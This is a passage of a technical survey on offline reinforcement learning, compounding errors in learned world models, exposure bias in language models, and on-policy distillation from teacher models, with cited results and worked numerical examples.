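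*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the idea to neural networks by adding a penalty to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the current policy prefers and raises those of recorded actions. Under mild conditions, the estimated value of the policy is then a lower bound on its true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) relates the size of the underestimate to the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the behaviour policy. If the new policy always takes one action, and the behaviour policy takes that action with probability β, the divergence is 1/β − 1. It is therefore 1 for an action taken half the time in the data and 99 for one taken 1% of the time.

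So the penalty depends on how common an action was, not how good it was, which can harm the learned policy when most of the recorded behaviour is bad. In the same paper, conservative Q-learning performed worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour mixed with expert behaviour rose.

*Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proposes a less crude method. It keeps every value function that fits the data well enough and judges a policy by the lowest total value any of them gives it. The method has better guarantees, but Jiang and Xie point out that practical versions with deep networks depart from the theory.

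Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, question whether pessimism is the right principle at all. In their simplest example, the data contain only one of two slot machines, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic learner plays that machine forever. Their learner instead trains on many plausible guesses about the other machine, so it learns to try it briefly and then settle on the better one. Over 100 plays this costs a little if the unseen machine is worse and gains a lot if it is better. (A doctor might not accept the trade, of course, because trying the unseen option can be dangerous.)

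### Why good features are not enough

Linear regression with the right features can predict well far from its training data, as long as the data vary in every feature direction. One might hope the same is true of value functions.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, assume that the value function of every policy is exactly linear in d known features and that the data cover all feature directions equally. They prove that, even then, any method may need on the order of (d/2)ᵀ examples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant, where T is the horizon.

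Their construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step, all well covered by the data, and one special state that the data never include. Under one of the two actions, the features make the special state worth √(d/2) times as much as an ordinary state, and that same action leads from every ordinary state to the special state of the next step. With d = 8, the values therefore double with every step back from the end, growing by a factor of 2²⁰ over 20 steps. Only the rewards at the last step give information about these values. To tell whether the policy is worth 0 or 1, the learner has to distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of one in a million, which takes about 10¹² examples.

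The features cover the special state in the sense that a linear fit determines its value. But the fit magnifies any error by a factor of 2, and the next fit uses the magnified error as its target. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that exponential lower bounds remain even when the learner observes exact rewards and transitions and gets the best possible data distribution for the class of problems.

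Wang and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this problem. The first is for the shift to be small enough. Ordinary least squares works if the factors by which the fits magnify errors have a bounded product over all steps. The second is Bellman completeness, which requires that using any function in the class as the estimated value of the next state produces a target for the current state that is also in the class. Then no fit in the sequence is misspecified. This condition is awkward because enlarging the class can break it, whereas in supervised learning a larger class can only bring the best fit closer to the truth.

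The table shows which combinations of assumptions are enough to learn a good policy from a number of examples that is polynomial in the horizon and doesn't depend on the number of states.

| Policies whose values the class contains | Bellman completeness | Policies the data cover | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Yes | One good policy | Yes |
| The best one | Yes | All | Yes |
| The best one | Yes | One good policy | No |
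| All, with linear values | Not assumed | All, recorded as separate steps | No |
| All, with linear values | Not assumed | All, recorded as whole trajectories | Yes |

*Offline Reinforcement Learning: Role of State Aggregation and Trajectory Data* (2024) reviews the two positive results that assume completeness, and *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves the negative one. The negative result for separate steps comes from Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Tkachuk and Weisz (2024), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*, show that this result no longer applies when the steps of each trajectory are kept together. That is encouraging because most real logs record whole trajectories.

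These are worst cases, but long tasks are also a problem for offline methods in practice. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) trained standard algorithms on datasets of up to about a billion examples. On complex, long tasks, their performance often levelled off far below the maximum, which the paper attributes partly to errors that build up as each value estimate relies on the next. Using n recorded rewards before each estimated value shortens this chain of estimates, and it helped substantially.

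The recorded rewards reflect the old policy's actions, though, so a large n has its own bias. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) found that results got worse as n grew on the longest task in OGBench, a set of offline benchmarks. Its method keeps the one-step target and adds a penalty when estimates several steps apart violate an inequality that correct values would satisfy. This method scaled to the longest task. In *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching*, Zheng, Zhan and Yan (2026) let the number of steps vary with the situation, and their method outperformed fixed-length methods across 50 OGBench tasks.

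### What fresh experience corrects

A learner that can act can correct its overestimates by trying the overrated actions and lowering its estimates when the rewards fall short. This is why only the watching agent failed in Fujimoto and colleagues' experiment. Fresh experience also avoids the exponential lower bound. Wang and colleagues note that with the same linear features, a polynomial number of examples is enough if the learner estimates values by running its current policy.

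But fresh experience comes from d_π, the states that the current policy reaches, so it corrects errors only there. The learner may never retry an action whose value it underestimates. On the toy road, a policy that has learned to stay in the centre collects no more data from the shoulder. If the car later slides onto the shoulder on ice, the policy's response depends on what, if anything, it learned there early in training.

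The correction also goes out of date when the policy changes, because the new policy reaches different states. The PPO algorithm reweights its most recent data by the one-step ratio of new to old action probabilities. This accounts for changes in the policy's actions within each state but not for changes in how often it reaches each state, so each update has to be small, as in conservative policy iteration.

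### Planning with a learned model

Collecting new experience on a real robot is slow and expensive. A learner can instead train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action, then practise on simulated sequences of steps, called rollouts. The model is trained on real states, but after the first step of a rollout its input is its own previous prediction.

If two different inputs lead to predictions at most L times as far apart as the inputs were, and each prediction is off by at most ε, the error after k steps is at most

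ε · (Lᵏ − 1) / (L − 1)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits this type of bound to Asadi and others (2018). With L = 1.1, errors grow as they did for the robot hand in the previous section, but an error of 1 mm per step adds up to only 32 mm if the rollout stops after 15 steps.

The policy's actions shift as well, since it is improving inside a model trained on an older policy's data. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the combined effect. Let ε_m be the model's one-step error, as a total variation distance, and ε_π the corresponding distance between the new and old policies' action probabilities. For full-length rollouts, the real total reward can fall short of the imagined one by at most

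2γ r_max (ε_m + 2ε_π) / (1 − γ)² + 4 r_max ε_π / (1 − γ)

where r_max is the largest reward per step. With γ = 0.99, a model error of 1% and no change of policy, this is 198 r_max. No policy can earn more than 100 r_max, so the bound is useless.

They therefore start each rollout from a real state in the data and continue it for only k steps. If ε_m is now the model's error on the states of the *new* policy, the bound simplifies to

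2 r_max · [γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ)² + k ε_m / (1 − γ)]

A longer rollout reduces the first term, because more of the experience comes from the new policy, but increases the second. The best k satisfies γᵏ ≈ ε_m/ε_π. For γ = 0.99, that is about 70 steps if the model error is half the policy change, and about 11 if it is nine tenths. If the model error is larger than the policy change, the best k is zero, and the learner shouldn't use the model. Without any assumption about how well the model generalizes, its error on the new policy's states can only be bounded by its old error plus 2ε_π. This bound is always larger than ε_π, so using it as the model error always makes the best k zero. Janner and colleagues measured the error instead, and found that it grew more slowly with policy change when the model had more training data.

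Short rollouts worked very well in the experiments. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the method performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the best comparable method without a model did after 3 million. On Hopper, the best schedule raised the rollout length k from 1 to 15 during training, but keeping k = 1 throughout retained much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but produced worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to learn from.

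Another remedy, which Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell proposed in 2015 as an adaptation of DAgger, is to train the model on its own predictions. Their method runs the model along a recorded sequence, pairs each predicted state with the recorded state one step later, adds these pairs to the dataset and retrains. The recorded states replace the expert's labels in DAgger, so no person has to label anything.

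The analogy with DAgger is imperfect. DAgger's expert gives the right action for the state the learner actually reached, whereas the recorded next state followed the recorded state and may not be what would follow the predicted one. The model therefore learns to return to the recorded trajectory, which is useful for prediction but isn't quite the true transition rule. This training also needs a recorded future, which doesn't exist for action sequences that nobody tried.

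Current models of robots and scenes, often called world models, are trained in many ways. *SkipWorld* (2026) trains a navigation model on its own predicted states. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) combines a one-step loss with a loss over whole rollouts. *FeelWorld* (2026), which models touch as well as vision, also adds random noise to the model's inputs, much as DART adds noise to demonstrations. The noise is about the size of the expected prediction error.

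These methods help, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that none of them eliminates the problem. *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) compared three models on six robot recordings. One followed the design of LeWorldModel, which learns only to predict one step ahead (*Fast LeWorldModel*, 2026). From step 50, its predictions began to deviate substantially in several recordings, and by step 100 they were severely corrupted in all three recordings of long tasks. A model trained on its own predictions did better, and a model trained with the paper's own mixture of methods did best. Within the range tested, longer imagined rollouts in that model led to better policies.

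Ni and colleagues also found long rollouts useful, for a reason specific to offline learning. A target built from k imagined rewards also includes an estimated value, which is the source of overestimation. This estimate is multiplied by γᵏ, so longer rollouts reduce its weight. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. Their method trains several models and stops a rollout when the models disagree too much, typically after 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 datasets, it was competitive with the leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven, while versions restricted to short rollouts failed because of severe overestimation.

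Janner and colleagues' advice to keep rollouts short was for a learner that kept collecting real experience. That experience could correct an inflated value estimate, so their learner had less to gain from longer rollouts.

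## Language models that read their own output

When a language model writes a long answer, most of its input is its own earlier output, as with a world model in a long rollout. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. A program generates text by drawing a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again.

Training a language model is behaviour cloning with the log loss on text that people wrote. The model learns to predict each token from the earlier tokens in this reference text, even where it would have written something else. Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on reference text and running on generated text.

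Exposure bias is a covariate shift caused by feedback, because a language model's earlier output becomes part of its later input. One complication is that the model can produce text no person would write, and there may be no fact about how people continue such text.

### Scheduled sampling and the early dispute

In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues proposed feeding the model some of its own tokens during training. At each position in a training text, the model receives the true previous token with probability ε, and otherwise a token drawn from its own predictions. The probability ε starts at 1 and falls during training.

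On image captions, this raised a standard score for overlap with human captions from 28.8 to 30.6. Bengio and colleagues won a 2015 captioning competition with it. Using only the model's own tokens from the start gave 11.2. Replacing tokens with random words gave 29.2, so part of the gain may have come from noise in general.

The method looks like DAgger with a gradual handover from the expert, but it uses the wrong labels. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are the only training texts and are equally common. If the text is "Los Angeles" and the program replaces "Los" with "New", the loss still rewards the model for predicting "Angeles", whereas DAgger's expert would have answered "York". With ε = 0.5, the best fit gives "York" a probability of only 75% after "New". With ε = 0, the probability is 50%, so the prediction doesn't depend on the first word.

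Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved for two-token sequences that scheduled sampling generally doesn't recover the true distribution, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Huszár suspected that the method had worked on image captions partly because training stopped before it converged.

Huszár also offered a different explanation for bad samples, which is that the log loss penalizes the wrong errors. Minimizing it minimizes the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the true distribution and Q the model's. This averages log(P/Q) over reference text. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), averages log(Q/P) over the model's own text. Suppose P gives two good answers 49.95% each and a nonsensical one 0.1%, and a limited model class contains only two candidates:

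| Candidate | Good answer 1 | Good answer 2 | Nonsense | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Narrow | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |

Forward KL heavily penalizes leaving out an answer that people give, so it favours the broad model, even though that model writes nonsense a fifth of the time. Reverse KL favours the narrow one. On this account, a model could write nonsense even if conditioning on its own earlier tokens caused no errors.

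Later work disagreed about how much exposure bias matters. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that it reduced the quality of generated text only to a limited extent, and that the reduction did not grow with the length of the preceding text. The models seemed able to recover from bad text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, analyzed generation as imitation learning and concluded that errors do accumulate and make the text worse. They also explained why perplexity, the usual measure of a language model, does not measure this effect. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss on reference text, so, like a driving test on recorded frames, it does not show how a model performs after its own mistakes.

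Both sides found some harm but disagreed about whether it grows with length. That depends on how well a model recovers, which can differ between models and tasks.

### Must long outputs fail?

According to a popular argument, a language model that reads its own output is almost certain to make an error if the output is long enough. If each token is wrong with probability e, the probability that n tokens are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.01, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) link the argument's assumptions to a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The calculation is the same as for the clifftop road, and it also assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that nothing can repair an error.

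Even if all three hold, the conclusion depends on the size of e. The probability of an error-free output falls to one half after about 0.69/e steps, which is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and 693 for 0.1%. Sinha and colleagues point out that a small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

They tested the premises on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

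When answering directly, without writing out any reasoning, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake. The error rate therefore rose as the task went on.

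Where the horizon-free guarantee for log-loss cloning applies, models trained on longer sequences may also have a lower error rate per token.

### Errors that lead to more errors

To test independence, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured how often the model made the next update correctly. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

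So errors are not independent, but this doesn't affect the probability of an error-free run, which (1 − e)ⁿ is meant to estimate. That probability depends only on the error rates after a correct history, and self-conditioning begins after the first error. Self-conditioning matters more for tasks that can tolerate a few mistakes, because it can turn one mistake into many.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning occurs because the model continues its context in the most likely way. A document with several wrong sums probably contains more, so predicting another wrong sum may be accurate for human-written text. This resembles the game with five levers, in which the learner wrongly treated its own random pulls as evidence from an expert. If this explanation is right, the problem is partly a change in p(y | x), because wrong sums in the reference text indicate a careless author, but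 the user wants correct sums whatever came before.

Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the text. They may also have approached each turn afresh because their earlier working was no longer in the context. Asking ordinary models to write out their reasoning did not remove the problem. Showing a model only the most recent turns helped, but that works only for tasks that don't need the older ones.

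Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested failed to add more than about six numbers reliably. With it, the longest sums that models got right at least 80% of the time were:

| Model (2025) | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

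If errors were independent and could not be corrected, GPT-5's result would imply an error rate of about one in 10,000 per addition. More recent models can complete even longer tasks. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) note in *The Horizon Gap* that the length of tasks leading models can complete has grown roughly exponentially over recent generations.

The popular argument depends most on its premise that errors can't be repaired. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 per step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.2 per step. In the long run it is off track about 0.01/(0.01 + 0.2), or 5%, of the time, so after 1,000 steps its chance of being on track is about 95%. Without recovery, as the popular argument assumes, that chance would be 0.004%.

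Whether models recover this well depends on the task. Sinha and colleagues examined failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures involved something like self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating an earlier mistake. Asking a model to check its own totals had mixed results, because the checks used up context and introduced new arithmetic errors. *The Horizon Gap* reports that models don't reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Programming agents often get such feedback, for example when a test fails.

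### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a language model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, which is usually larger. The traditional method is to clone text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation uses the student's text instead:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each answer and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
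3. The loss compares the two models' probabilities at each position, usually by the reverse KL divergence from the student to the teacher.
4. Training adjusts the student to reduce this loss, treating the answers as fixed.
5. The updated student writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Some versions compare only the two models' probabilities for the token the student wrote. If the student gave that token 60% and the teacher gave it 1%, the penalty is log(0.6/0.01) = 4.1. If the teacher gave it 90% instead, the penalty is −0.4, a small reward.

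On-policy distillation is a close relative of DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. Unlike in scheduled sampling, the label fits the text that the student wrote. After "New", for example, the teacher still assigns a high probability to "York". Labeling also takes little compute, because one pass of the teacher's network over a finished answer gives probabilities for every position. But on-policy distillation usually trains on the newest answers instead of all the data so far, so the proof for DAgger doesn't automatically apply.

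Developers now use the method to train production models, according to *CoRD* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites Alibaba's Qwen3 models and work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that developers use it for large language models after their initial training.

This success was theoretically puzzling, because log-loss cloning is already close to optimal when the expert is reliable and the model class contains the expert. Several papers from 2026 examine cases where one of these conditions does not hold.

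### Learning from a teacher that makes mistakes

*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* considers a teacher that follows a good policy with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts at random. The student should perform as well as the good policy, rather than only matching the noisy teacher. Such noise is common in language models because sampling from the teacher sometimes produces a low-probability token.

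In the worst case, learning from the teacher's recorded text takes an amount of data that grows as (1 − η)^(−T). For η = 0.1 and T = 100, this factor is about 37,600. Suppose any slip leads to a part of the tree of possible texts that the good policy never enters. To learn the good policy's last action, the student then needs recordings without a slip in the first 99 steps, and only about one recording in 34,000 qualifies. The factor is harmless when slips are rare enough. For η = 0.01 and T = 100, it is only 2.7.

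A student that can question the teacher doesn't have to wait for a flawless recording, because it can follow the good policy as far as it has learned it and then ask about the next step. Each answer is wrong a tenth of the time, but asking repeatedly averages out the noise. The paper proves that the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with T if the student knows the noise distribution. If the good policy is deterministic and the noise isn't too strong or concentrated on a few actions, the student doesn't need to know this distribution, and the number of rounds doesn't depend on T.

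The student must also avoid adding its own noise, so the versions tested in the paper always choose the student's most likely token. Standard on-policy distillation instead samples tokens from the student's probabilities.

In one experiment, a small network was trained to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write out the intermediate results. The noisy teacher had a 20% chance of making an error at each token, and everything it wrote after its first error was random. It would write even 31 tokens without an error only about once in 1,000 attempts. The new method reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions. When the teacher made no errors, cloning learned fastest.

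Results on school mathematics problems were more mixed. The student and teacher were Gemma 3 models with 270 million and one billion parameters, respectively. With a normal teacher, which solved 60% of the problems, every on-policy method clearly beat cloning. When the teacher was so noisy that it solved none, the student learned something useful only with the reverse-KL version of the new method.

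The theory therefore supports questioning the teacher about the student's text, but not every detail of how developers do it. The theory also assumes that slips are equally likely at every step. Real teachers may repeat the same mistake in the same place, and asking again can't average that out.

### Students that can't match the teacher

Small students often can't reproduce everything their teacher does, so the problem is misspecified. In *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026) ask how close a student can come to the best one in its class, measured by the reverse KL divergence between whole sequences. They prove that common on-policy objectives can fail to find a nearly perfect student.

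A two-token example shows the mechanism. The teacher starts with A 90% of the time and with B otherwise. The model class contains only two students. The good student always starts with A and then matches the teacher exactly. Its divergence after B would be 10, but it never writes B. The bad student starts with A or B equally often, matches the teacher after A, and has a divergence of 5 after B. The table gives each student's total divergence when the loss averages over text that one of them wrote.

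| Text written by | Loss of the good student | Loss of the bad student |
|---|---|---|
| The good student | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The bad student | 5.1 | 3.0 |

The good student has a loss of 0.1 on its own text, and the bad student has a loss of 3.0 on its own text. But if training starts with the bad student, it compares the two on the bad student's text, where the bad student has the lower loss. Training therefore keeps the bad student, which writes more text of the same kind. DAgger got stuck in the same way on the road with three forks.

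Liu and colleagues solve this by giving less weight to text that a candidate would rarely write. They multiply the loss at each point by the candidate's probability of reaching it divided by the probability for the student who wrote the text, with this ratio capped at 1. In the example, this removes the good student's loss after B, because the good student never writes B. They also cap the total loss on each text so that a few texts with very large losses can't dominate. With both changes, on-policy learning achieves the best possible rate, provided a student's total divergence is not concentrated in a few extreme texts.

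Minimizing reverse KL divergence doesn't require the student to write any text, because training on the teacher's text can achieve the same rate. The method sums the reverse KL over each of the teacher's texts, caps each sum at 1 and chooses the student with the lowest average. This average is over the teacher's distribution, whereas the goal concerns the student's, but the cap ensures that the difference worsens the result by at most a constant factor.

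Training on the student's text can even be worse than training on the teacher's if the teacher reveals only the probability of the token that was written. A student that never generates the teacher's most probable token gets no signal that the teacher rates it highly, while the teacher's own text shows which tokens it prefers. In the worst case, on-policy learning then needs far more data. Using the teacher's full next-token distribution is safer when it is available.

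These results concern how much data is needed, not how much computation. The on-policy algorithm keeps a separate weight for every student in the class, which is impossible when the class contains every possible setting of a neural network's parameters. The constants can also grow with the length of the text.

Reverse KL has a weakness of its own, which Di and colleagues study with several teachers. A single confidently wrong teacher can do much more damage than under forward KL. Forward KL leads to the arithmetic average of the teachers' distributions, and reverse KL to their normalized geometric average. Suppose an expert gives the right answer a probability of 99.9%, and another teacher spreads its probability evenly over 100 answers. The arithmetic average gives the right answer about 50%, and the geometric one 76%, because the uniform teacher has little influence on it. If there are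 instead only two possible answers, and the second teacher gives the right one a probability of one in a million, the arithmetic average still gives it about 50%, but the geometric one gives it only 3%.

### When the teacher reads the student's text

Like the people who corrected a robot arm with a mouse, a language model used as a teacher can be an unreliable expert. In *Backtracking When It Strays*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) use the term reversed exposure bias to mean that the student's text can be as unfamiliar to the teacher as the teacher's text is to the student. They found that the teacher's next-token distributions on the two kinds of text grew further apart as the text got longer.

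*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that when the teacher took over an answer the student had begun, the teacher's chance of reaching the right result fell quickly towards the student's own as the student's part got longer. Training the student on only the first 30% of each answer worked about as well as training it on the whole answer, while training on only the last 30% taught it almost nothing.

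The teacher may fail because it handles the student's text poorly, or because the student has already made a mistake that is hard to undo. A better teacher might not help much in the second case. In both cases, the useful corrections come early in the text.

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* therefore gives later tokens less weight as disagreement between the two models accumulates. For a student with four billion parameters, accuracy on a mathematics competition after ten training steps was 49.3% with this weighting and 42.4% without it. By the end of training the difference had narrowed to 49.7% against 48.0%, so the main benefit was faster learning.

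Wang and colleagues instead intervene while the student is writing. If the teacher assigns a reasoning step too low a probability, their program finds the earlier step where the student went wrong, and the teacher writes a correction starting from just before that step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student learns to recover. Average performance on reasoning tasks improved by about 3%.

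### Whose text to train on

On-policy distillation trains the student only on its own text. If the teacher can produce a better start to a solution but the student almost never does, the student rarely learns how to continue from it. Chen and colleagues compared students with their teachers on text written by the student and on text drawn from the teacher's distribution. Before training, the reverse KL divergence was 1.5 to 2.4 times larger on the teacher's text.

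Forty steps of on-policy distillation removed only 15% of the divergence on the teacher's texts for a student with four billion parameters. Chen and colleagues' method, CoRD, removed 22% in the same number of steps. It keeps the loss but draws the training text from a compromise between the two models, with probabilities proportional to

(student's probability)^0.4 · (teacher's probability)^0.6

Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The compromise distribution gives them 43% and 57%. If the student proposes the first token, the program keeps it with probability 0.43/0.8, or about 54%, and otherwise substitutes the second. If the student proposes the second, the program always keeps it. This produces exactly the compromise distribution with as few substitutions as possible. In training, the program replaced about 7% of tokens,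 and fewer as the student improved.

Across six students, CoRD raised the average share of mathematics problems solved by 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points over on-policy distillation. Doubling the number of on-policy training steps didn't help the one student tested. Letting the teacher choose tokens at random positions, at about the same overall rate, did little better than no intervention on one student and slightly worse on another, so the gain seems to come from intervening where the models disagree. The training answers were at most 320 tokens long, though, so these experiments provide little evidence about the drift that affects long answers.

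These results suggest that whether to train the student on the teacher's text or on its own depends mainly on the teacher's reliability and the student's capacity. If the teacher's text is nearly free of errors and the student can represent the teacher's policy, cloning that text is enough and may well be the fastest method. The case for using the student's own text is strongest when the teacher's samples contain errors that the student shouldn't copy. The student should then generate its most likely tokens, so that it doesn't add errors of its own.

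When a student is too small to match its teacher, theory favours neither the teacher's text nor the student's own, but on-policy methods did better in the experiment with the normal Gemma teacher. Such a student should probably learn from the teacher's text first. That gives it a better starting point, which makes training less likely to settle on a bad student and keeps the student's answers closer to text on which the teacher's feedback is useful. The student's own text then shows which mistakes it still makes, but some text steered by the teacher remains useful for solutions the student would not find by itself.
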